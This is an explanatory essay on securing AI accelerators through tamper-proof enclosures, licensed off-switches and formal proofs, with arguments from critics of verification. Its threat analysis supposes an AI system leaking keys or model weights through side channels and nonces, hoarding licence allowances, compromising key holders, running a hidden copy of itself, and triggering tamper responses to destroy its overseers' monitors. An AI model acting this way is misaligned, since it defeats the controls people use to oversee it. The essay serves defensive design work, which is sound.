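A chip with a proof of security could still be breached if the attacker has physical abilities the proof didn't account for, if the chip has manufacturing faults, or if it runs at temperatures outside the assumed range. If each of these has a 1% chance of happening, the chance of a breach is at most 3%. Without a proof, mistakes in the designers' reasoning would add to the risk, perhaps by a lot for a complicated device. Engineers can measure manufacturing faults and temperatures, but they can only guess how likely it is that an AI system that doesn't exist yet will have abilities the proof didn't account for.

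### The case for requiring a proof

Testing can only cover the attacks that somebody thought to try. That may be enough against a thief who copies known methods. But an attacker that can search far more possibilities will look for the cases the testers missed, and a record of failed attacks is little evidence about those. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore argue that physical security must be provable to withstand a superintelligent adversary.

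One proposal would apply the methods of theoretical cryptography to hardware. Cryptographers define what an attacker can do, then prove that no attacker within those limits can succeed. Doing the same for hardware would require formal models of the device, the adversary's abilities, and the acceptable and unacceptable outcomes. A protected device might carry sensors for temperature, pressure, acceleration, radiation, and electric and magnetic fields. A precise contract would state when the device should warn other devices on its network and when it should erase its secrets. Because an attacker could feed false data to a single sensor, the device would compare readings from several. Ideally, a proof would show that the sensors detect every physically possible attack.

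Tegmark and Omohundro list all this among their challenge problems, so they do not claim that anyone has done it. Cryptography is only a partly reassuring precedent, because most of its proofs assume that some mathematical problem is hard, and Omohundro acknowledges that quantum computers would break some of those assumptions. Still, cryptographers can usually say in one line what an attacker may do, while nobody has an equally short list of what an attacker may do to a chip.

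In *flexHEG*, a talk about the design that Petrie and Aarne studied, Davidad suggests how to get such a proof. Davidad (David Dalrymple) wrote the founding thesis for a programme on mathematically guaranteed AI safety at ARIA, a British research funder. He is confident that a sufficiently capable defender eventually wins in software. He says a project of the American defence research agency DARPA showed between 2013 and 2017 that people can write software with no exploitable bugs. He considers it "less clearly possible" to secure hardware against physical and electromagnetic attacks.

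His optimism about hardware comes from physics. Influences travel through space without jumping, so anything that reaches the inside of an enclosure must cross its surface, which has a finite area. Signals that spread out from a source also weaken with the square of the distance. He argues that it should therefore be possible to list every way of getting information out and block each one with noise. Sensors at the surface would detect intrusions, and many tiny fuses, buried among the structures that generate the memory's encryption keys, would disable the processor.

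### Does Gödel's theorem apply to the device?

Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that proof is unavoidable. Gödel's completeness theorem states that in first-order logic, the standard language of formal mathematics, anything true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Since computers have finitely many states, Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that if a safety property has no proof, somebody can violate it. A powerful AI system might find the violation.

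For a completely specified digital circuit, a safety property can be either proved or shown to fail. The axioms can describe a finite machine without leaving any of its behavior unspecified, so if the property fails, an actual sequence of states violates it. Finding the proof or the violating sequence may still be hard. A circuit with only 1,000 bits of memory has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states, or about 10³⁰¹, so a useful proof has to reason about many states at once.

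A "model" in Gödel's completeness theorem is any mathematical structure that satisfies the axioms, and it need not match the real device. Suppose the axioms for the sensor mesh set no lower limit on the width of a drill. Then in some model, an attacker drills a hole 0.001 millimetres wide and reaches the key, so the axioms cannot prove that the device is safe, even though perhaps nobody can make such a drill. The missing proof could mean that the device is unsafe or that the axioms are incomplete, and the theorem does not show which.

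A successful proof guarantees the safety property in every structure that satisfies the axioms, but somebody still has to establish that the device satisfies them. Rowhammer works because real memory violates the usual axiom that reading one location leaves the others unchanged. Omohundro, who uses this example himself, proposes adding a formal model of the electrical effects. That would cover Rowhammer, but it would also add new axioms for somebody to check.

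Tegmark and Omohundro recognise the difficulty in one of their challenge problems, where they say that a computation can approximate any physical system and that a key task is to bound the error. Until someone bounds the error for an enclosure, the finite-state argument covers the guarantee processor's logic but not the enclosure around it.

Omohundro's more practical version of the argument, which doesn't rely on Gödel, is that a complex system is very unlikely to be safe by accident. If its designers cannot explain why an attack would fail, users have little reason to trust it. That is a good reason to demand an explicit argument for its safety, although an argument about physical hardware will usually include some measurements.

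### What has to cross the surface

By Dalrymple's argument from locality, defenders only have to consider what an AI system can do to one surface, rather than everything it might do in the world. But an accelerator cannot sit inside a perfectly closed surface. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) identifies cooling and the fast connections between chips as particular difficulties, because both have to link the inside of an enclosure with the outside.

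| What crosses | Why designers cannot block it | What a proof would have to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Power | The accelerator may use 1,200 watts | No change in the supply can cause a useful error, and power use reveals no secrets |
| Heat and coolant | Nearly all of that power leaves as heat | No tool or beam can pass through the cooling channels, and the sensors work at every temperature an attacker can produce |
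| Data | Work and rule updates go in, and results come out | Every message passes through the guarantee processor, which handles all possible messages correctly |
| Maintenance | Parts fail | Opening the enclosure erases the keys, and only an honest process can install new ones |

It is easier to list the physical channels into a device than everything an attacker could send through them. An attack can come through the power cable, for example. Petrie and Aarne note that a well-timed disturbance in the supply voltage can make an unprotected device accept firmware without a valid signature. A proof would have to cover every possible pattern of voltage over time, or show that a filter removes the dangerous ones.

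Formal methods are most promising for the data connection, because engineers can write an exact specification for messages. Dalrymple wants the rules to be updatable about every ten minutes and suggests a one-way link, which could deliver them while physically preventing the AI system from sending anything back. But the accelerator still needs a way to send out the results of its ordinary work.

His plan to mask leaks with noise could lead to a real theorem. Claude Shannon showed in 1948 that a channel with bandwidth *B*, signal power *P* and random noise power *N* can reliably carry at most

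*C* = *B* log₂(1 + *P*/*N*)

bits per second. Suppose that an enclosure leaks over a bandwidth of one megahertz and the noise is a billion times stronger than the signal. The limit is then about 0.0014 bits per second, so a 256-bit key would take at least 49 hours to get out. A system that replaced the key every day would stay ahead of the leak. The limit applies to any method of encoding, so it would hold even if a brilliant AI system inside the enclosure were deliberately sending the key.

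The result depends on how accurately the noise has been measured. If an attacker improved the signal-to-noise ratio a thousandfold, by getting closer to the source or cancelling some of the noise, the 49 hours would shrink to three minutes. A large model is much safer than a key, because a terabyte of weights would take about 180 million years to leak at the original rate and 180,000 years even with the thousandfold improvement.

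The inverse-square law gives less protection against an owner, who can put an instrument right against the enclosure. It also does not apply to a focused laser beam or to signals that travel along a wire.

An AI adversary poses a further problem for the locality argument because it may already be running on the accelerator inside the enclosure. The outer surface protects the chip from outside attack but does not separate the accelerator from the guarantee processor. Hara and Nikova include a talk by Maria Méndez Real of Université Bretagne-Sud on software attacks that use a chip's own energy-saving controls to cause errors without physical access. A proof against an AI system would therefore need a second boundary, between the accelerator and the guarantee processor. Putting both processors on one chip makes it harder for an outsider to tamper with the signals between them, but could make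 this boundary harder to establish if they share a power supply.

### The critics, and Omohundro's reply

In 2024 Andrew Dickson published a critique of plans to make AI safe through formal verification. His basic objection is that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while AI threats happen in the physical world. For example, engineers used a formal tool to check that the software on the *Perseverance* Mars lander would not fail through its own bugs, but this did not prove that the spacecraft would land, or even that a faulty transistor would not crash the computer. Dickson notes that about half of all Mars missions have failed, and cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to 40%.

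He adds that useful models need accurate data about the starting state of the world, and that obtaining this data is often the most expensive part. A buyer also has to know that their machine is the one described in the proof. Checking this could require continual physical inspections, so a proof would not remove the need for trust.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software testing tool, argues in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that proving a system safe requires building a model of the world and then convincing everyone else that the model matches reality. He thinks this moves the problem without solving it. He would rather spend the time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why.

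Both critics take many of their examples from biology, such as proving that a DNA sequence is harmless to people. A chip enclosure is a much easier case because it is a manufactured object with a known design, and its rule can be as simple as erasing a key when a wire breaks. Young (2025) supports keeping the rule simple, arguing in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that no specification of an ambiguous idea such as "harm" can be complete. He is developing a framework for physical limits that hold whatever the software does. Dickson's points about the starting state and the complexity of living things therefore matter less here, but his question about whether the machine matches the proof applies in full.

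Omohundro replied to Dickson that engineers can design a system from the start so that it can be proved safe against a stated class of attackers, so nobody needs to verify arbitrary systems. A proof also doesn't require simulating everything that might happen. His example is a mass on a spring. Its total energy *H* stays constant, so its distance from the centre can never exceed √(2*H*/*k*), where *k* is the stiffness of the spring. This limit can be proved without calculating the motion moment by moment. The mesh proof similarly covers every hole above a certain width without simulating any drilling.

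He also argued that the laws of physics are well enough known. He cites the physicist Sean Carroll, who says that current theory accurately predicts everything in ordinary experience at energies below 10¹¹ electronvolts. Chemical bonds involve less than ten electronvolts, so an attacker would need extraordinary equipment to exploit unknown physics. One critic answered that engineers rarely derive a material's behaviour from fundamental laws, and instead rely on approximations and measurements that suit one application. For chips, the critic's point seems more important, because Rowhammer and laser imaging use well-known physics, and the attackers succeeded because somebody had left those effects out of a simpler model.

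The same critic said that he could follow all the design rules for a bridge and still build one that collapsed, because the rules assume an engineer who wants it to stand. Omohundro agreed that today's engineering practices would probably not withstand powerful adversaries, which is why he wants stricter models. He also conceded that nobody can prevent all physical failures, but he hopes for a reliable upper limit on their probability and for designs that limit the damage and an attacker's ability to cause it. Until proofs can cover whole systems, he expects people to combine verified parts in unverified ways, with each unproven part a potential weakness.

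The critics also concede that formal verification is useful. Dickson expects it to keep improving the software in critical systems, and Hatfield-Dodds wants it in a portfolio of safety methods. Both sides could probably agree to verify the logic of a flexHEG's guarantee processor. They disagree about whether anyone can write down *A* so that a much more capable attacker would not escape it.

Hatfield-Dodds is right that choosing *A* is threat modelling, but moving the problem there can still be useful if it makes the problem easier to examine. The mesh proof replaces the vague claim that a box is secure with the claim that no attacker can make a hole narrower than 0.3 millimetres without breaking a wire. Rival companies and states could test that claim and would probably find it false quite soon, which is better than discovering the weakness after installing a million chips.

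### Formal proofs from 2025 and 2026

There appears to be no published formal proof that a physical enclosure resists tampering. The closest results are about software, messages and the leakage of secrets.

*Tamper-Proofing with Self-Modifying Code* (2026) comes closest to the form of the theorem. It describes software that checks whether it has been altered, and gives four results verified in the proof assistant Lean. The model has five levels of attacker and eight numbered assumptions, which play the roles of *A* and *E*. The paper explicitly assumes what the processor and operating system can do, and how quickly, but does not prove that this holds for real machines, so anyone who wants to rely on the results knows what to check.

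According to Silicon Saxony's *Barkhausen Institute machine tested security for digital systems*, another proof, formalised in the Rocq proof assistant, shows that remote attestation is exactly as secure as the digital signatures it uses. The proof appears in *Formally-verified Security against Forgery of Remote Attestation using SSProve* (2025). The TEE.fail attack does not contradict a result of this kind, because a proof that nobody can forge signatures without the key offers no protection once somebody has stolen the key.

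Masking, which splits each secret into parts, has proofs that involve a physical quantity. At the March 2026 meeting that Hara and Nikova describe, Rei Ueno of Kyoto University presented an upper limit on the success rate of side-channel attacks. The limit falls exponentially as the number of parts grows. Sugawara cautioned that masking still needs a low enough signal-to-noise ratio to reach a given level of security. In another talk, Elif Bilge Kavun reported that a neural network had recovered a key from a masked implementation with only nine well-aligned measurements. Her target came from a standard research dataset, so the result does not predict how an accelerator would fare, but it shows that masking can guarantee little in unfavourable conditions.

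A proof for an enclosure would also have to remain useful for as long as the chip does. Omohundro wants designs that people can update as they learn more. A flexHEG could receive new rules within minutes, but an enclosure's wire mesh can't be replaced over a network. If an accelerator stays in service for six years, its proof must cover attackers with whatever abilities AI systems have in the sixth year.

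## Which designs hold up best against an AI attacker?

Even if designers cannot predict what attackers will be able to do in six years, they can decide how many separate things an attacker must get right. Most locks can be defeated with a single success. Petrie's embedded off-switch is meant to require many, by putting thousands of small locks on each accelerator that an attacker would have to defeat without damaging the chip.

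### Thousands of locks on one chip

Petrie calls each lock a security block. It works like a dead man's switch, which stops a machine unless somebody keeps approving its use. He chose this approach because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a stolen chip that may be shielded or offline. Each block goes through the same steps:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero, and the part of the chip it controls does not work.
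2. The block generates a random number, called a nonce. The chip's owner passes it to an authoriser, such as a regulator or a group of states.
3. If the authoriser approves, it uses a private key to sign a licence for that nonce.
4. The block checks the signature with the matching public key, which is part of its circuit. If the signature is valid, the block increases its allowance by a set amount.
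5. Every operation the block controls uses up one unit of the allowance. When none is left, the block halts that part of the chip.

The operation the block controls can be very simple, such as sending a piece of data left or right, as long as the chip cannot work properly without it.

Most of a block's circuitry checks signatures, which takes roughly 9,000 logic gates, so a block needs about 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an NVIDIA H100. Petrie acknowledges that the blocks could still complicate the chip's layout and that a flaw in them could stop legitimate users from using the chip.

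Petrie assumes the attackers are a secret $1 billion project and a state, and an AI system that directed a company or state could have similar resources. An AI system working against the owner might not need to unlock anything, because the blocks do not examine what the chip computes. A hidden copy on a licensed accelerator could run for as long as the owner kept renewing the licences. Petrie suggests that later versions could license only particular model weights or approved workloads.

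Such a system could also use the nonces to send out information. Each chip has to export about 10 kilobytes of them through a control processor that Petrie treats as untrusted. If an AI system could replace the nonces with its own data, each export could carry more than 300 secret keys of 256 bits. At two exports a day, one chip would take over 100,000 years to send out a terabyte of model weights, so the risk is mainly that keys and short messages would get out.

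### If every edit has to succeed

An attacker with a very precise ion beam might try to cut each block out of the circuit. Petrie would make this risky by placing the security transistors right beside the ones that do useful work. He would also give blocks duplicate counters, so that one edit would not be enough, and hide some blocks inside the accelerator's memory stacks.

Suppose that an attacker must make *k* edits, each edit succeeds with probability *p*, and a single failure ruins the chip. The share of chips that still work afterwards is

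*pᵏ*.

| Reliability of each edit | Working chips after 1,000 edits | Working chips after 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.004% | Practically none |
| 99.9% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 99.99% | 90% | 37% |

At 99% reliability per block, an attacker who wanted 10,000 working chips would need to start with about 230 million, far more than exist. At 99.9%, about 27,000 would be enough. More precise robots and instruments could therefore make the attack practical quite suddenly, after it had looked hopeless for years. Designers could offset a tenfold drop in the attacker's failure rate by using ten times as many blocks, but only in new chips.

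A rough budget for the $1 billion project assumes that an accelerator costs $30,000, a suitable instrument costs $500,000 and each edit takes ten minutes. If 99.9% of edits succeed, the project would spend about $810 million on chips. To finish in a year, it would also need about 520 instruments running day and night, at a cost of $260 million. The total would be about $1.07 billion, slightly over budget. If 99.99% of edits succeed, the total would fall to about $440 million. The prices and times are guesses, and most common ion-beam tools are still too coarse for the latest chips, but the estimate suggests that an AI system would gain more from steadier machines than from faster analysis.

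The calculation also depends on how much damage a chip can tolerate. Petrie writes in one place that an attacker must get around every block, and in another that disabling most of them would be enough. Manufacturers already sell accelerators with a few faulty processing units switched off. If an attacker's software could avoid up to 20 ruined spots out of 1,000, edits that each succeed 99% of the time would still leave more than 99% of the chips usable. The blocks should therefore control functions for which the chip has no spare. Petrie also recommends checking in the finished layout that every path for data or computation passes through several blocks.

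Similar arithmetic applies to antifuses that permanently disable a chip after tampering. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, ask whether an automated ion beam could quickly repair them. If an attacker had to repair a million antifuses on each chip without a mistake, even a 99.999% success rate per repair would save only about 0.005% of the chips.

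### Attacks on every lock at once

Thousands of locks help only if the attacker has to defeat each one separately. A factory prints all the locks from the same set of masks, so somebody who altered the design file before the masks were made could remove every lock with one change. They could also make the locks accept a second public key, which would be harder to notice because genuine licences would still work. As with any trojan in the masks, inspectors would have a good chance of finding either change by comparing a few chips with a trustworthy copy of the design.

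A mistake in the signature-checking circuit would also be in every block, and an AI system would have to find it only once. Petrie proposes mixing several kinds of block on the same chip. Some could use signature methods meant to resist quantum computers, others could share a secret key with the authoriser, and a few could use no cryptography.

A block without cryptography would share 10,000 secret bits with the authoriser, and each licence would have to contain the 50 bits that the nonce selects. After five years of roughly monthly licences, an attacker who had saved them all would know at most half the bits. Guessing the rest of a licence would take about 2²⁵ attempts, or a year at one attempt per second.

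A year of guessing is weak protection if the attacker can work on many blocks in parallel. These blocks also keep their secrets in antifuses, the kind of memory that researchers read on the RP2350 microcontroller. But every block has its own secret, so an attacker who found a flaw in the main design would still have to extract or guess thousands of secrets.

A disturbance in the supply voltage can also reach many blocks at once and could make them skip the signature check. Petrie proposes that blocks run their checks at random times, so that no single disturbance would disrupt all of them. Detectors could also reset a block's allowance to zero when they detect a disturbance.

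### What other measures leave open

Other designs protect against different parts of an attack. The table shows what each would do against an AI system.

| Measure | Route it closes | Route it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No shared secrets on the chips | Opening one chip to unlock many | Stealing the authoriser's private key |
| Regular "all OK" signals, followed by inspection | Working on a chip unnoticed for weeks | Forging the signal, or misleading the inspector |
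| Short licences | Using stolen chips for long | Misusing chips that still have a licence |
| Keys held by a quorum | Bribing, deceiving or hacking one key holder | Deceiving several holders in the same way |
| Processors from several makers that vote | A trojan in one maker's processor | A false measurement that all the processors rely on |
| Guarded data centres | Bringing in tools or taking out chips | Software attacks, and staff who are allowed inside |

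The main version of the off-switch needs no secret on the chip because the blocks only check signatures. Attestation still needs a secret, so each chip should have its own key. Petrie similarly suggests that the authoriser use a different licensing key for each batch of chips.

Petrie and Aarne suggest having accelerators frequently send an "all OK" signal and investigating any that stop. But ordinary faults would also interrupt the signal. At the interruption rate of Meta's training run, a site with 10,000 accelerators would produce about five alarms a day if each interruption silenced one accelerator. An AI system could try to hide an attack among these alarms, especially if it wrote the fault reports.

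Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose adding evidence that the owner cannot easily rewrite. The chips would log when they were switched off, and a trusted party would install tamper-resistant cameras that could not see what the chips were computing. The authoriser could also refuse new licences to chips that the owner claimed to have lost. An attacker could then hide a chip only by giving up its licence, so this evidence is much more useful with an off-switch than alone.

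A guarded data centre is effectively a very large secure enclosure. It can protect chips that are already installed, whereas an embedded off-switch requires a new generation of chips. Guards could stop someone from attaching a device to the memory bus or taking an accelerator to a laboratory. Petrie considers physical control of data centres the most straightforward way to govern chips, but notes that chips are often located where there is little oversight, for commercial and strategic reasons.

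If an AI system directs the owner, the guards need to answer to someone else. For chip factories, Aarne and Petrie propose having a representative of each major bloc on site at all times, and data centres could do the same. Such guards would combine well with the off-switch, because they would make it difficult to tamper with the chips, and the off-switch would make stolen chips much less useful.

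Neither would stop a technician from swapping parts during a repair. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests pairing components so that they compare identifiers and do not work in a new combination. Anyone authorized to pair replacement parts would then become another target.

### How long should a licence last, and who should sign it?

A shorter licence gives an attacker less time to use a chip after the authoriser withdraws approval. If approval ended at a random point in a three-month licence, the chip could keep running for 45 days on average. With a one-day licence, the average would be 12 hours. But if communications failed for longer than the licences lasted, every chip would stop. Petrie therefore suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a backup.

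Petrie and Aarne warn that if a licence counts operations, as Petrie's does, an owner could secretly leave a chip idle to save up its allowance. An AI system directing the owner could do this on many chips and then use the saved allowances for one forbidden training run. Reports of each chip's use might reveal the plan, and a secure clock could make unused allowance expire.

Short licences also require many signatures. In one of Petrie's calculations, there are a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, and every block needs two licences a day, so the authoriser would have to sign about 23,000 licences a second. People could decide which chips were eligible, but computers would have to do the signing. An AI system might therefore attack those computers instead of trying to persuade the officials in charge of them.

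Petrie would make this harder by requiring several independent parties to cooperate to use the signing keys. Suppose an AI system has an independent 10% chance of gaining control of each of five key holders. It might try to forge licences for its own chips, or to block genuine licences for someone else's.

| Signatures required | Chance that it can forge a licence | Chance that it can block a licence |
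|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 41% | 0.001% |
| Any three of five | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five | 0.001% | 41% |

Aarne and Petrie suggest that a licence from any one of several major states could be enough to keep a chip running, so that no state could switch off another's chips by itself. This is a sensible protection against abusive governments but a poor one against an AI attacker, which would need to break into only the least secure state's signing system. Requiring signatures from three of five holders balances the two risks better. It would help less if all five used the same security software or took advice from the same AI model, because one successful attack could then reach several of them.

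An attacker who controlled enough keys might also make that control permanent. Davidad wants a quorum to be able to change its own membership, so that an arrangement that starts with a few countries can later include more. A compromised quorum could use the same power to remove honest members. Petrie and Aarne propose requiring more signatures for more important changes, which would at least make removing members harder than issuing a false licence.

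Some safeguards against abuse of the rules would leave room for a small hidden system. Aarne and Petrie consider letting chips in small clusters with slow connections run anything, whatever the current rules say. They would set the limit at roughly the amount of computing power that malicious actors could get anyway. That might be acceptable if the danger was a large training run, but it could be enough for an AI system to run one copy of itself. They also note that nobody could fix a security flaw in an irrevocable fallback of this kind without the users' cooperation.

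Voting processors involve a similar trade-off. Aarne and Petrie describe a device with two guarantee processors from rival blocs, which locks if their outputs differ. An attacker would have to corrupt both processors to bypass the rules, but only one to stop the chip. If each had a 5% chance of being corrupted, the chance of a bypass would be 0.25% and the chance of a stoppage almost 10%. With three processors and a majority vote, both chances would be about 0.7%, as long as the chip kept working when one processor disagreed.

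The circuit that counts the votes would still need protection that everybody trusted. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting it inside several nested enclosures, each made by a different bloc. They estimate that duplicating components might raise the cost of security from about 5% to 10% of the chip's cost. That seems a reasonable price for protection against a trojan in one processor, but duplication would not help if somebody fed all the processors the same false measurements.

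### Using the protection to disable other people's chips

An AI system might deliberately trigger a tamper response to destroy a rival developer's accelerators or the computers that its overseers use to monitor it. It could do this without getting past the enclosure, because anything the sensors register as an attempted break-in would set off the response.

Petrie and colleagues recognise the danger and require that nobody can maliciously trigger the tamper response at scale. They briefly recommend designing the sensors so that such attacks do not work, and testing thoroughly for false alarms. Even if the tamper response is separate from the guarantee processor, so that no remote command can set it off, an attacker could still act through the systems that control the building's cooling and power. The sensors respond to temperature, and in the 2024 design the response also starts if both the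 main power and the battery fail. The building's control systems therefore need protection as well.

A successful attack on 10,000 accelerators at $30,000 each would destroy $300 million of equipment. The threat alone could be useful for blackmail.

Designers can reduce the risk of destroying chips by accident by requiring several sensors to agree, but this makes real tampering easier. Petrie and Aarne favour many sensors that can each trigger the response independently, so that an attacker cannot disable the whole system at one point. Suppose each accelerator's enclosure has 20 sensors, each with a 0.1% chance of a false alarm per year. If any one sensor could destroy the chip, a site with 10,000 accelerators would lose about 200 a year by accident. If two had to agree, it would lose at most about two a year, but an attacker could set off one sensor without destroying the chip.

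Agreement between sensors is stronger evidence of a breach if they measure different things. A cooling failure could set off every temperature sensor in a building, but it should not cut the wires in an enclosure's wall. Designers could also have ambiguous alarms stop the chip until an inspector has examined it, and reserve destruction for stronger evidence of a breach. This would suit a site that inspectors could reach quickly, but a state that openly broke a treaty would keep them out and use the time to work on the stopped chips.

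The embedded off-switch is less vulnerable to this kind of sabotage, because an attacker who blocks new licences stops the chips only until deliveries resume. Losing every copy of the signing keys, however, would disable the chips permanently. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several countries or regions, although each extra copy gives an attacker another chance to steal the keys.

Sabotage could also begin at the design stage. Petrie and Aarne warn that a state might hide a backdoor that shuts down another country's accelerators on a certain date, or one that slows its research by causing small errors. They compare the second kind to Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let rival blocs build enclosures for each other's chips, but not each other's guarantee processors, because a deliberate flaw in the licensing system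 could let one bloc restrict the other's chips.

Aarne and Petrie also worry about the opposite case, in which a state secretly finds a flaw that frees its own chips from the rules. It could then refuse to sign any change to the rules, leaving everyone else bound by them. They think this possibility alone might make some states reject rules they could not quickly abandon. An AI system that directed a state would have good reason to look for such a flaw.

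### Can defenders' AI keep up?

Defenders will also have AI systems, and they can start work long before an attacker sees the chip. They have the complete design, as many samples as they want and lawful access to laboratories. Aarne and Petrie propose giving security researchers randomly chosen devices to attack, and paying authorised teams, including intelligence agencies, if they manage to compromise the production process. AI agents could do much of the analysis for these teams, though people or robots would still have to do the physical tests.

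Davidad expects AI to make formal verification much cheaper, which would help defenders in software. Early evidence supports this. Tegmark and Omohundro report that an OpenAI system proved 56.5% of the theorems in the MetaMath library in 2020, and that a Meta system proved 82.6% in 2022. But someone still has to write the specifications and verify large amounts of existing code, such as NVIDIA's drivers.

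A simple model shows why better AI on both sides might favour defenders. Suppose that a design starts with *m* serious flaws. Defenders find and repair each with probability *d*, and the attacker finds each remaining flaw with probability *a*. If these events are independent, the attacker finds at least one usable flaw with probability

1 − (1 − *a*(1 − *d*))ᵐ.

Suppose a design has 20 flaws, the defenders find 90% of them, and an attacker finds 20% of the rest. The attacker then has a 33% chance of success. If better AI raises the defenders' rate to 99% and the attacker's to 90%, the attacker's chance falls to 17%, because the defenders miss only a tenth as many flaws as before.

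The model overestimates defenders' chances if there is a kind of attack they never test for. One flaw that they had no chance of finding would raise the attacker's chance of success to at least 90%. Such a flaw is more likely in an enclosure than in software, because nobody has a complete list of physical attacks. The attacker can also choose among the chip, the maintenance staff, the licence servers and accelerators with no protection at all. If a defender makes the guarantee processor ten times harder to break, the attacker may just switch to one of the other targets.

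Defenders also must decide how far to trust their own AI systems, which might share an attacker's aims or have the same blind spots. They can test a reported attack on a real chip and check a proof with a small, trusted program. A report that an AI system looked for flaws and found none is much harder to check. Defenders should therefore rely on AI mainly for results they can verify, and give the same design to several different models to review.

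Flaws in the circuits or the enclosure are also hard to repair, and they usually remain until someone replaces the hardware. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* points out that attackers have more time to search for flaws when chips have longer lives, and that a corrected new generation makes them start again. Because AI speeds up the search more than the physical work, a new generation would still set back an attacker who had to defeat thousands of separate locks on every chip, but it would delay one looking for a single flaw shared by every chip much less.
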